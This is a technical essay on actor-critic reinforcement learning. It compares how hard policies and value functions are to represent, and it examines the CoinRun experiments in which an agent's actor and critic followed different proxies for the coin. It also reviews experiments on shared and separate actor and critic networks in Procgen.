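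The problem behind the second bound is a row of states in which moving left carries no penalty and staying put carries a larger penalty the further right the agent is. The best policy is to keep moving left until the agent reaches the end, where staying has no penalty. Each state has a twin with identical features, where the penalty for staying is smaller by ε. Averaging the pair makes staying in the original state look just good enough to tie with moving. In a simulation with 200 states, approximate policy iteration found an optimal policy in its second iteration, then lost it and ended up alternating between two bad ones, while policy gradient converged to the optimum.

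Both methods had the same policies available, because any deterministic policy that takes the same action throughout each group of states is the greedy choice for some set of grouped action values. Russo therefore attributes the difference to how each method searches, not to what it can represent. As a practical parallel, he points to Tetris, where several researchers scored much higher than approximate policy iteration by tuning a value function's parameters for the score instead of for accurate prediction.

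A further theorem shows that approximate policy iteration produces the same sequence of policies as one form of policy gradient if it weights each state by how often the current policy visits it and changes the policy gradually. Russo gives a second example in which a method that uses this weighting without gradual changes still cycles between bad policies.

Suppose a critic uses the same groups as the actor and predicts action values by least squares, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. The proof implies that the policy gradient computed from its predictions is exactly right for every change the actor can make, even if the predictions are wrong for every individual state. The critic's remaining errors concern distinctions that the actor cannot act on, so an accurate actor is not evidence that the critic has learned accurate values.

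Russo's ε can also greatly overstate what an actor loses by ignoring information. In the two corridors at γ = 0.9, an actor that always goes right loses nothing by ignoring which of the 16 cells it is in. Yet merging all 16 cells gives ε = 10, because one step to the right is worth 10 beside the coin and nothing at the start if the agent otherwise always moves left. The bound then allows a regret of 20 per step, even though no policy's return, scaled the same way, can exceed 1.

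### A circuit that is easier to run than to predict

Computational complexity theory can be used to compare policies and value functions only by how hard they are to represent. The measure is how the size and depth of a circuit that computes each one must grow as the problem gets larger. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) uses this measure to construct MDPs in which the optimal policy is much simpler than the optimal value function.

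Their construction starts from the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. This problem is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Complexity theorists widely believe that no P-complete problem has an efficient parallel solution.

In the MDP, the state contains the full description of a circuit with n nodes, along with a value of 0, 1 or unknown for each node. All values start as unknown. An action selects a node, and the environment fills in that node's value if its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the output node ends up with the value 1.

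An optimal policy is to select the lowest-numbered node whose inputs are known and whose own value is not. This rule is optimal because it reaches the output and earns the reward if the output is 1, and no policy can earn anything if the output is 0. A constant-depth circuit can implement the rule by checking all the nodes at once and picking the first that qualifies. As n grows, the circuit's number of layers stays fixed and its number of gates grows only polynomially.

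Consider a circuit with five nodes:

- Node 1 is the constant 1.
- Node 2 is the constant 0.
- Node 3 is node 1 OR node 2.
- Node 4 is NOT node 2.
- Node 5, the output, is node 3 AND node 4.

The policy selects the nodes in order, and the output is 1. If node 4 were NOT node 1 instead, the best actions would still be to select the same nodes in the same order, but the output, and with it the value of the starting state, would be 0. To predict that value, the critic has to compute the output before the agent does, which is the circuit value problem itself. The result therefore applies to V at the start as well as to Q, which Feng and Zhong analyse.

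Feng and Zhong's proof that the lowest-numbered rule is optimal works if the reward comes once, at the end. As printed, however, the definition gives a reward of 1 on every step at which the output node holds a 1. An agent would then get more reward by skipping nodes that the output doesn't depend on, so the rule would not always be optimal. The policy is so simple partly because, with a single reward at the end, the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner.

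Feng and Zhong also construct an MDP in which the policy is as hard as the values. It uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a formula whose clauses contain three terms each. The agent can give up at the start for a reward of 0.5, or it can try setting the variables one by one, which earns 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Trying is the right first action exactly when the formula has a solution. Choosing the right first action and computing its value are both NP-complete, so neither is harder by this measure.

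The policy has to depend on the outcome because the agent has the option to give up. Adding a similar option to the circuit problem would remove the gap there too, since the agent should take the 0.5 if the output will be 0 and continue if it will be 1. An actor can ignore how well things will turn out only when the best action is the same either way. Deciding whether an attempt is worth making can require the same prediction that the critic makes.

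Feng and Zhong prove one result that holds beyond their constructions. Since an optimal policy picks the action with the highest optimal action value, a circuit that computes those values needs only some extra comparisons to compute the policy. If the number of actions grows at most polynomially, the optimal Q function can therefore be simpler than the policy only by the circuitry needed for those comparisons. The argument does not extend to V, which doesn't distinguish between actions.

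### Neural networks and hard value functions

Feng and Zhong prove that the separation also holds for neural networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision. These networks can represent the optimal policy of the circuit problem, but they cannot represent its optimal action values unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The same is true of transformers with a fixed number of layers. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had earlier constructed a simple environment whose value function cannot be computed by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Feng and Zhong point out that the difficulty comes from taking a majority vote, which a neural network with a fixed number of layers can do, so the earlier construction doesn't establish a gap for neural networks.

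These results concern exact answers for all circuits as n grows. For any fixed n, a wide enough network could store the answer for every state, and an agent in training encounters only some of the possible circuits. A critic might predict values well on most of those circuits without being able to solve the general problem.

A harder value function doesn't necessarily leave a critic with fewer proxies, because it rules them out only to the extent that the critic can fit it. Suppose half the circuits end in an OR gate and half in an AND gate, and the inputs to that final gate are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is then 1 in three quarters of the circuits that end in OR and one quarter of those that end in AND. A critic too shallow to evaluate the circuits can use the type of the last gate to cut its root-mean-square error at the start from 0.5 to 0.43. The gate type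 is a proxy, and relying on it would mislead the critic on new circuits with different inputs. The actor could remain optimal by choosing the first node that is ready.

### Fitting small networks to trained agents

To test their hierarchy outside constructed problems, Feng and Zhong used four control tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Ant and InvertedPendulum. They trained agents with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and used them to generate datasets of 30,000 to 300,000 samples. They then trained small networks, with two or three layers and 16 or 32 units per layer, to reproduce either the policy or the action values. To make the errors comparable, they divided each network's root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the values it was trained to predict.

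The error was larger for action values than for the policy in all four tasks, at every network and dataset size, averaged over five random seeds. This is evidence that policies can be easier to approximate than action values in tasks that weren't designed to favor policies, at least for small networks. The networks in the test were far smaller than TD3's actor and critic, which had 256 units per layer, and the test used a trained agent in place of an optimal one.

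The comparison also doesn't isolate action ranking. In these tasks an action is a set of continuous control signals, so a network that reproduces the policy has to predict magnitudes too. The policy's lower error must therefore come from something other than ranking, such as a smoother dependence on the state. Feng and Zhong also measured the size of the errors, not what the networks had learned to detect, so the results don't show how many features would have been enough for either network.

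Feng and Zhong recognize that their full hierarchy, which also ranks models of the environment as simpler than policies, does not hold for every MDP. If an MDP has complicated transitions and no rewards, for example, the model is more complex than the policy or the value function. They suspect that such cases are unusual in practice but leave a general classification as an open problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, states that learning the policy can be easier or harder than learning the state values, depending on the problem. Constructed MDPs show that large gaps can exist, but not how common they are in ordinary tasks.

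A value function that is easy to represent does not necessarily make learning easy. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) builds MDPs from logical formulas. In these MDPs, the optimal policy's value is a linear function of a few features, so a linear critic could represent it exactly, but learning is still exponentially hard in the worst case.

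Capacity limits also matter less in large networks. Anderson's Q-learner came close to the optimal return with just one extra hidden unit, and the actors and critics in current agents often have hundreds of units per layer. Networks that large have room for features they don't need, so the minimum size required for an actor or a critic doesn't determine which features it will learn.

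## CoinRun agents whose actor and critic followed different proxies

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested its actor and critic separately. The actor kept moving right wherever the coin was. The critic's predictions were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The paper grew out of *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021).

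### The game and the agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not trained on. A program generates each level, so the layout varies. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid buzzsaws, moving enemies and chasms. The coin lies at the right end, beside a tall wall, and gives the only reward.

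Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, using the version in Procgen, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games. Garcin and colleagues explain that in every Procgen game, the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. Langosco and colleagues' agent had no memory and saw one image at a time, so it had to choose each action and predict each return from the part of the level on screen.

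The game resembles the two corridors with obstacles added. The actor has to detect the obstacles but can ignore both the coin and the wall.

In new levels with the coin in a random place, the agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only by accident. This shows that the actor followed a proxy, but it doesn't show whether the actor was heading for the wall or just moving right, or whether the critic responded to the coin.

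### Removing the coin from the critic's view

To find out what the critic responded to, Langosco and colleagues compared its output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. In training, the coin and the end of the level always appear together, so the informative images are those that show only one of them:

| Image | Possible in training? | Critic that tracks the coin | Critic that tracks the end wall | Observed output |
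|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of level, coin | Yes | High | High | High |
| End of level, no coin | No | Low | High | High |
| Earlier in level, coin | No | High | Low | Low |
| Earlier in level, no coin | Yes | Low | Low | Low |

The critic's average output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no statistically significant effect at any stage. A small effect could have gone undetected, but a critic that weighted the coin and the wall equally, like the even mixture in the corridors, should have responded clearly to the coin's absence.

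A critic is supposed to predict the return of the current policy, but this critic's prediction was wrong at the end of a level without a coin, even for an actor that ignores coins. An agent that keeps moving right from there will earn nothing, yet the critic's output was as high as if the coin were there.

### Attribution maps and an earlier CoinRun critic

The comparison of images doesn't identify which part of the end-of-level scene raises the critic's output. Langosco and colleagues looked for it with attribution maps. They computed the gradient of the critic's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Then they divided each map by its largest value and blurred it. In both training and test levels, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps sometimes also highlighted enemies and buzzsaws.

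These maps are weaker evidence than the comparison of images. The signs of the attributions were often hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the predicted return, so Langosco and colleagues relied only on the attributions' size. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

A gradient can also miss a feature that has reached its full effect. Suppose a coin detector with activation a adds min(a, 1) to the predicted value. At a = 3, the gradient is zero because a slight change in a has no effect, even though removing the coin would lower the prediction by 1.

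*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used integrated gradients, which avoids this problem. This method adds up the gradient as a layer's activations rise from zero to their actual values. In the example, it assigns the detector its full contribution of 1. The contributions of all the activations add up to the critic's actual output minus its output when the whole layer is zero.

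Their agent had trained for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. It failed only about 1 level in 200. The method usually gave coins a positive contribution to the predicted value and enemies a negative one. For a single step, the prediction jumped from 95% to 98% of the full reward because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. If success were certain, 95% would correspond to a coin about 50 steps away and 98% to one about 20 steps away.

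Hilton and colleagues found a critic that responded to coins, while Langosco and colleagues found one with no detectable response to them. The results are compatible because the two agents differed in network, training length and game version. The yellow-brown shape was also next to a wall, so the critic in the earlier study may have responded to coins only in their usual place.

A more general reason not to infer a critic's proxy from attributions on ordinary levels is that different weights on the coin and the wall can give the same predictions in training. Hilton and colleagues note that if the predicted value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, a network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The same was true in the corridors, where only the sum of the two weights mattered. An attribution method can describe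 the combination that a particular network uses, but seeing how that combination affects predictions when the coin and wall are apart requires images that separate them.

Hilton and colleagues also edited their network, and in this case the actor and critic depended on the same features. They identified a feature that contributed to the critic's predictions and appeared to detect buzzsaws, then removed it from a layer that the actor also used. The agent then died on a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. They did not edit the coin feature, which would have directly tested whether the actor used it.

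When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its predicted value rose smoothly towards the end of each level. They took this as a sign that the critic had memorised how many steps remained. The features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects, much as the corridor critic combined background colour with steps taken. The 100-level agent completed over 99.9% of its training levels but only about 62% to 64% of levels drawn from the full range. An agent trained on 100,000 levels, the number Langosco and colleagues used, completed over 99% of both, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result Langosco and colleagues later found.

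### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish an actor that heads for the wall from one that moves right. Moving the coin can't do this, because both actors end up at the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. The agent still kept moving right.

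Langosco and colleagues argue that an actor consistent with the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it after passing through. The claim that it would have stayed is too strong. As in the corridors, the state value is highest just before the agent touches the coin, where the right action is still to move right, so stepping forward from that point is consistent with the critic.

The agent's behavior starts to contradict the critic's predictions on the other side of the wall. There, the agent has received no reward, the critic's output is lower than it was at the wall, and turning back would lead to states with higher predicted values. An actor that chose actions by comparing those predictions would turn back. The agent kept going, which is stronger evidence than the 114 passages alone that the actor and critic followed different proxies.

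PPO does not require the actor and critic to agree in such a situation. The critic's output affects the actor's weights during training, but the trained actor doesn't use it when choosing an action. Neither network had been trained on states beyond the wall, where the disagreement appeared.

### "Move right" and the predicted asymmetry

The experiment fits the asymmetry if the claim is about features. The rule "move right" was good enough for the actor, and it needs no information about where the reward is. The critic outputs a number, not a direction, so it has no equivalent rule. A critic that ignored the approaching end of the level would have made larger errors in training, so training favoured some feature that marks the end, such as the wall.

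Both networks followed a proxy, so the result doesn't support the claim that a trained actor is more likely than a trained critic to follow one. Predicting returns took more information than choosing actions, but none of the extra information had to come from the coin, because the wall predicted the return equally well. The figures of 950 and 114 are counts of images and encounters with the wall, not of independently trained networks, so they can't show how often training would produce this pair of proxies.

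Langosco and colleagues say the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A proxy is non-robust if it stops tracking the intended objective when the environment changes. The wall is the critic's proxy for the coin, and moving right is the actor's proxy for reaching the wall.

The phrase suggests that the actor got its proxy from the critic, and the training method makes this possible. PPO usually estimates the advantage by generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the one-step estimates δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) from successive steps, with weights that shrink the further ahead they lie:

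Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so each further step multiplies the weight by about 0.949. A coin's reward has a weight of about 0.07 from 50 steps away and about 0.005 from 100 steps away. Far from the end of a level, the actor therefore learns almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions.

But a critic that tracked the coin would also have trained the actor to move right. Its predictions would have risen in the same training states, and moving right would have received the same advantages. "Move right" is as direct a proxy for reaching the coin as for reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that differences between the two networks could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

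They explain the different failures by different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. But the difference may come partly from the networks' objectives. "Move right" satisfies only the actor's objective, so the networks could have diverged even if training favoured simple solutions equally strongly in both. Inductive bias is still needed to explain why the critic relied on the wall instead of the coin, and why the actor moved right instead of heading for the wall or the coin, because the objectives allowed all of these options.

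In the 2021 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues suggest that the actor learned to move right because that behavior is simple in terms of actions. They call such a shortcut an action-space proxy and distinguish it from observation ambiguity, in which several visible features mark the goal. They classify CoinRun as a case of an action-space proxy, which describes the actor well. Observation ambiguity better describes the critic's failure, since the coin and the wall are both visible and both predict the reward.

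### A shared trunk and a discount factor of 0.999

The paper's appendix describes the actor and the critic in this experiment as feedforward networks on top of a shared residual convolutional network, which processes the image. Langosco and colleagues based their implementation on Lee's public code, *train procgen pytorch*.

Sharing a trunk therefore doesn't force an actor and a critic to follow the same proxy. The critic's output depended on the wall, so the trunk must have passed information about the wall to both the critic and the actor. The actor's own layers could still produce "move right" without using that information.

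The actor and critic shared even more of their network in the agent that Hilton and colleagues studied. Its last layer computed the predicted value and nine action outputs from the same 512 features. Such an actor and critic differ only in how they weight those features, which is the linear case described for the corridors.

Both objectives trained the shared trunk, so the results also don't show which features an actor would have learned without a critic, or a critic without an actor. *Phasic Policy Gradient* reports that the two objectives can interfere with each other when their networks share parameters.

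Both agents used a discount factor of 0.999, so distance to the coin had little effect on the expected return, as in the corridors at that rate. For an agent certain to reach the coin, a critic that always predicted the average value over the last 100 steps would have a root-mean-square error of only about 0.027 of the full reward. The CoinRun critic can't remove all of this error because it has no memory and the end of the level is visible only when the agent is close.

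Discounting alone therefore put only weak pressure on the critic to detect the end of the level. The risk of failure added stronger pressure while the agent was still learning, as it did with the obstacles in the corridors, because seeing the end wall is good evidence that most of the danger is over. The published tests examined the trained agent, so they don't show when the feature formed.

### Rival explanations

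The divergence might also have causes other than the number of features that would suffice for each network:

- **Different weighting of states.** The actor's updates are largest where the estimated advantages are large, while the critic's are largest where its predictions are furthest off, so the two networks may have learned mainly from different parts of the level.
- **A weak learning signal for a confident actor.** With two actions, the expected policy gradient on the actor's preference is p(1 − p) times the difference between their action values, where p is the probability of the first action, so it is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.
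- **Unreliable predictions on unfamiliar images.** No training image showed the agent beyond the end wall, so the critic's lower output there may be a reaction to a strange scene and not a sign that it tracks the wall.

If the second explanation is right, an actor that learned "move right" early had little pressure to replace it, even if a more precise rule would have earned slightly more. PPO's entropy bonus works against this by rewarding the actor for keeping its probabilities spread out. Langosco and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01. They don't report how confident the actor was, so the strength of this effect is unknown.

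The third explanation has some independent support. Hilton and colleagues found a second brief error, in which their critic's prediction fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the agent as a buzzsaw. These errors occurred on ordinary levels and were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. A critic that makes errors on ordinary images may do worse on impossible ones. But random errors would not easily explain why the critic's average output stayed high at the end of levels without a coin. The evidence that the critic tracked the end of the level is therefore stronger than the evidence for how to interpret its output beyond the wall.

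An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the trained actor fixed and training new critics on its experience, using different weights on the states for each. If the critics still tracked the wall, the weighting would be an unlikely cause. Testing them on harmless but unfamiliar scenery would show how much unfamiliarity alone lowers a critic's output.

### Replications of the behaviour

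Shah and colleagues later reproduced the actor's part of the result. They trained an agent with the coin in its usual place and found that it went to the end of the level, typically ignoring a coin in the middle.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training with the same number of levels and steps, then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that cycled randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down, which got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, and Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that it came from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. In one level they show, the agent jumps against the right wall indefinitely with the coin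 in view behind it.

Neither replication repeats the tests of the critic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also judges agents by their behaviour, in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. It scores each policy again with a reward for reaching the proxy, such as the corner where the cheese used to be, to check that low returns came from pursuing a proxy and not from incompetence. This measures the actor's proxy well but gives no information about the value head.

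Armstrong and colleagues gave their algorithm, ACE, the rewards from the training levels and unlabelled images from 50 levels with the coin in a new place. ACE produced two hypotheses about the source of the reward: reaching the right end and getting the coin. A person chose the second, and an agent trained on it collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two, without the human choice, collected it in 65.42%. Because ACE is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how it arrived at the hypotheses. But both fit the training rewards, and the same ambiguity allowed the critic to rely on the wall.

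## Experiments with shared and separate networks

If the actor and critic share a trunk, the critic's need for more information could also benefit the actor, because training the critic can add features that the actor would not have learned alone. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent had nine action outputs, so its actor needed only nine weights to use one more shared feature, whereas learning to compute that feature from pixels takes far more. A critic's coin detector could therefore become the easiest feature for the actor to use, even if many proxies would also satisfy the actor's objective.

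This feature-sharing counterpoint assumes that the critic adds features closer to the intended objective than those the actor would otherwise use, and that the actor comes to depend on them. Researchers have compared shared and separate networks mainly to improve scores, but their results are relevant to both assumptions.

### Two Ninja levels

In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right, and nothing otherwise. Raileanu and Fergus describe two levels whose opening scenes are equivalent apart from their backgrounds. The agent, the bombs and the platform are in the same places, so the right first action is the same. But a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. At the discount factor they used, 0.999, the starting values are:

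- Short level, black background: 10 × 0.999^24 = 9.76
- Long level, blue background: 10 × 0.999^50 = 9.51

The agent can't see the end of either level from the start, and the two scenes differ in background but not in anything relevant to play. A critic can therefore reduce its error by associating a black background with a higher value. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that predicting value accurately in such games requires level-specific features that the optimal policy doesn't need.

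They regard these extra features as a source of overfitting. The background has no effect on the return, and a new level with a black background could be long. Their version of the asymmetry therefore gives no reason to think a critic is more closely tied to the goal than an actor. It suggests that a shared trunk may give the actor more proxies, which is the opposite of what would support the counterpoint.

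The 0.25 difference between the two values is small, as in the corridors at this discount factor, but failures create much larger differences. PPO's average score on its Ninja training levels was 7.3, so it failed about 27% of the time. A level that the agent always fails has a value of 0, almost 10 less than one it always completes. If the fatal hazard is out of view at the start, the critic can predict the failure only by recognising the level. Level-specific features are then useful to the critic for a stronger reason than in the example.

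The critic's predictions were consistent with its having memorised episode lengths. In an agent trained on 200 levels, the predicted value rose almost linearly over an episode, as the true value does at this discount factor. The predicted value showed no such trend in an agent trained on 10,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in CoinRun.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents with six training-set sizes between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones but had larger value errors. They interpret this as support for a trade-off between accurate values and general policies when the actor and critic share a network. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because more levels would make memorisation harder for the critic and give the actor more varied practice even if neither affected the other.

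### Predicting advantages instead of values

Raileanu and Fergus argue that the obvious remedy, giving the actor its own network, removes a useful training signal. The value loss gives a denser and less noisy signal than the policy gradient, which depends on which action the agent happened to try and on a rough estimate of that action's advantage. The two researchers therefore looked for a substitute that would train the actor's features without rewarding it for memorising levels.

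Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), uses a value network that only predicts V and a policy network with two outputs. One output gives the action probabilities, and the other predicts the advantage of the chosen action. The policy network maximizes:

J = J_π + α_s · S − α_a · L_A

J_π is PPO's policy objective, S is the entropy bonus and L_A is the squared error of the predicted advantages. α_s and α_a are the weights on S and L_A.

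Advantages carry less information about a level's length than values do. If the agent stands still for one step at the start of a Ninja level and then plays as usual, the reward arrives one step later and the return falls from V to 0.999V. The advantage of standing still is therefore −0.001V, which is −0.00976 in the short level and −0.00951 in the long one. The values differ by 0.25 but the advantages by only 0.00025, so the policy network gains almost nothing by learning the background.

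A second algorithm, Invariant DAAC (IDAAC), also trains a discriminator, a network that receives the features of two observations from the same episode and predicts which came first. The policy network learns features that make the order hard to predict, so they are less likely to encode how far the episode has progressed, and with it how many steps remain.

### Results on new levels

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps. The scores below are percentages of PPO's score on the same kind of level, so the two columns have different baselines:

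| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG, the algorithm from *Phasic Policy Gradient*, uses value prediction to train the actor's features. According to the text of the DAAC paper, DAAC and IDAAC beat every other method on training levels too, but PPG scores higher there in the paper's own table. PPG's higher training scores and lower scores on new levels are what one would expect from the overfitting argument.

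Results varied widely between games. On new levels, IDAAC scored 5.0 times as much as PPO in BigFish and 4.5 times as much in Plunder. In the other 14 games, the published scores average about 1.34 times PPO's for IDAAC and 1.31 times for PPG, so most of IDAAC's lead over PPG comes from BigFish and Plunder.

A closer test comes from Climber, Ninja and Jumper, which Raileanu and Fergus single out because the agent sees only part of each level and levels vary considerably in length. PPG and IDAAC happened to reach the same training scores in all three:

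| Game | Training score, both | New levels, PPG | New levels, IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 10.2 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Ninja | 8.9 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Jumper | 8.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

In Climber, PPG lost most of its score on new levels, while IDAAC kept most of its score. In Ninja and Jumper, the differences are small, about the size of the variation between runs. Value features may therefore do serious harm in one game and hardly any in others with similar properties. In StarPilot and Chaser, PPG scored well above IDAAC on new levels.

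To find out which part of DAAC mattered, Raileanu and Fergus replaced the policy network's advantage output with a value output and kept the separate value network. This version did worse than DAAC in most games, on both training and new levels. Overfitting could explain the lower scores on new levels but not those on training levels. Value prediction must also have interfered with learning the policy, or advantages must have been a better training signal for another reason. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

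### Phasic Policy Gradient

The strongest evidence for the counterpoint comes from *Phasic Policy Gradient*. It compares PPO with features shared between actor and critic to PPO with two separate networks, and calls sharing "critical" in Procgen. According to Raileanu and Fergus, the version with separate networks made no visible progress in many of the games. Sharing is often unnecessary in tasks with simpler inputs, so *Phasic Policy Gradient* conjectures that it matters in Procgen because the agent has to learn from images.

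PPG tries to keep the benefit of shared features while limiting the conflict between the two objectives. It uses separate networks, but the policy network has an extra output that predicts values. Training alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the agent collects 32 rounds of experience. After each round, the policy network trains with PPO's objective and the value network learns to predict returns.
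2. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network's extra output learns to predict the returns stored from all 32 rounds, in six passes over the data. The value network also gets further training.

In the auxiliary phase the policy network minimizes:

L = ½ · E[ ( V_θ(s) − V̂ )² ] + β · E[ KL(π_old, π_θ) ]

The first term rewards accurate value predictions. The second penalizes changes in the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The network can therefore learn features that predict value while its behaviour stays nearly the same. The extra output exists only to help the network learn these features, and the agent doesn't use it when choosing actions.

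PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. Part of the gain could have come from a more accurate value network, since the auxiliary phase also trains that network. As a test, moving the value network's additional training into the policy phase lowered performance only slightly. The paper concludes that in Procgen, feature sharing contributes more to the gain than the additional accuracy does.

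Two further variants show that value training can also interfere with the actor. Performance was worse when auxiliary phases were too frequent, probably because each one disturbed the policy. But a single network did almost as well as two when the value gradient could change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. So when and how the value gradient reaches the actor's features seems to matter more than whether the actor and critic are separate networks.

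These experiments measured how quickly agents learned, not how well they performed on new levels or after the goal had moved. They show that value training can produce features that help an actor, but those features could represent hazards or the agent's own position, so the results don't show that the actor learned to track the source of the reward.

### When plain separation works

Garcin and colleagues got the opposite result when they separated PPO's networks. The separate networks scored higher than the shared network on both training and new Procgen levels, without any auxiliary value or advantage prediction. They also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the difference.

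Later work cites PPG and DAAC as evidence that fully separating the actor and critic networks improves learning. This simplifies the earlier results, because both papers also added a new training signal to replace the value gradient the actor lost, and neither recommended separation alone.

A likely cause of the disagreement is how often each network trained on the same data. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, the shared network made three passes over each batch for both objectives. With separate networks, the actor made one pass and the critic nine. *Phasic Policy Gradient* had found that one pass was usually close to best for the policy, while value prediction benefited from more. If its separate version of PPO kept the usual three passes for both networks, it did not benefit from being able to set a different number for each. *Phasic Policy Gradient* also trained for 100 million steps,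 compared with 25 million in Garcin and colleagues' experiments, so the number of passes may not be the whole explanation.

The results suggest that an actor does not always need the critic's features to learn from images. A separate actor can learn well if its critic is accurate enough to supply good advantage estimates.

### Four measures of what the networks encode

Scores can't show which information a network contains. Garcin and colleagues therefore measured it directly, using mutual information:

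I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent.

For a cell picked at random from the 16, identifying which of the two corridors it is in takes 0.95 bits of information. The background colour supplies all of it, the exact state value supplies 0.20 bits, and the rule "go right" supplies none. Because the state value supplies some, even a critic that measures distance and memorises nothing carries some information about the level.

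Let Z stand for the features that a network computes from an observation, and Z′ for its features one step later. L is the identity of the training level, V is the discounted return that the agent went on to collect, and A is the action it took between the two steps. The table gives the change for PPO on Procgen when each network has its own features instead of a shared trunk:

| Measure | What a high value means | Separate actor | Separate critic |
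|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | The features identify the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V) | The features predict the return | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Two successive sets of features reveal the action taken | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | The features at one step are informative about those at the next | −96% | +324% |

The last two measures concern the game's dynamics, and they moved in opposite directions for the two networks. A critic's features should be informative about the next step because successive values are closely linked. In the corridors, for example, each step to the right multiplies the value by 1/0.9. An actor needs only what determines the present action. In the assembly line, for example, the next part may be sound or defective whatever the present one is. The actor's features also became better at revealing actions, which makes sense because the actor chooses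 them.

For a more direct comparison, Garcin and colleagues also divided the information about level identity in each network's features by the information about it in the observations. By this estimate, the separate critic retained 88.4% of the available information, the shared trunk 65.2%, and the separate actor 52.3%. This supports the claim that predicting returns uses more level-specific information than choosing actions does.

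The difference in training passes also complicates this result, because a critic that trains nine times on each batch has more opportunity to memorise levels than an actor that trains once. But Garcin and colleagues report that the networks specialised in every benchmark they studied, including continuous-control tasks in which the separate actor and critic each made one pass. Different amounts of training are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

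The measurements are also estimates, based on 4,096 time steps per trained agent and a method that infers entropy from the distances between neighbouring data points. They describe how much information the features contain, not how many different features would have been sufficient.

### Why a separate actor still carries value information

Separating the networks removed the value loss from the actor's network, yet the actor's information about returns rose by 37%. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The advantage estimates might train the actor to extract value information from its observations, or the critic might influence which situations the agent visits, so that the observations themselves contain more value information.

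To distinguish the two explanations, they measured the fraction of available value information that the actor retained. It was 89.3% with a shared trunk and 90.1% with separate networks, a difference well within the margin of error. The actor's observations had therefore become more informative about the return, while the actor had not become better at extracting value information from them.

The critic can have this effect because its predictions shape the policy, and the policy determines which states both networks receive next. Garcin and colleagues argue that the critic biases the agent towards experience that makes the critic's task easier.

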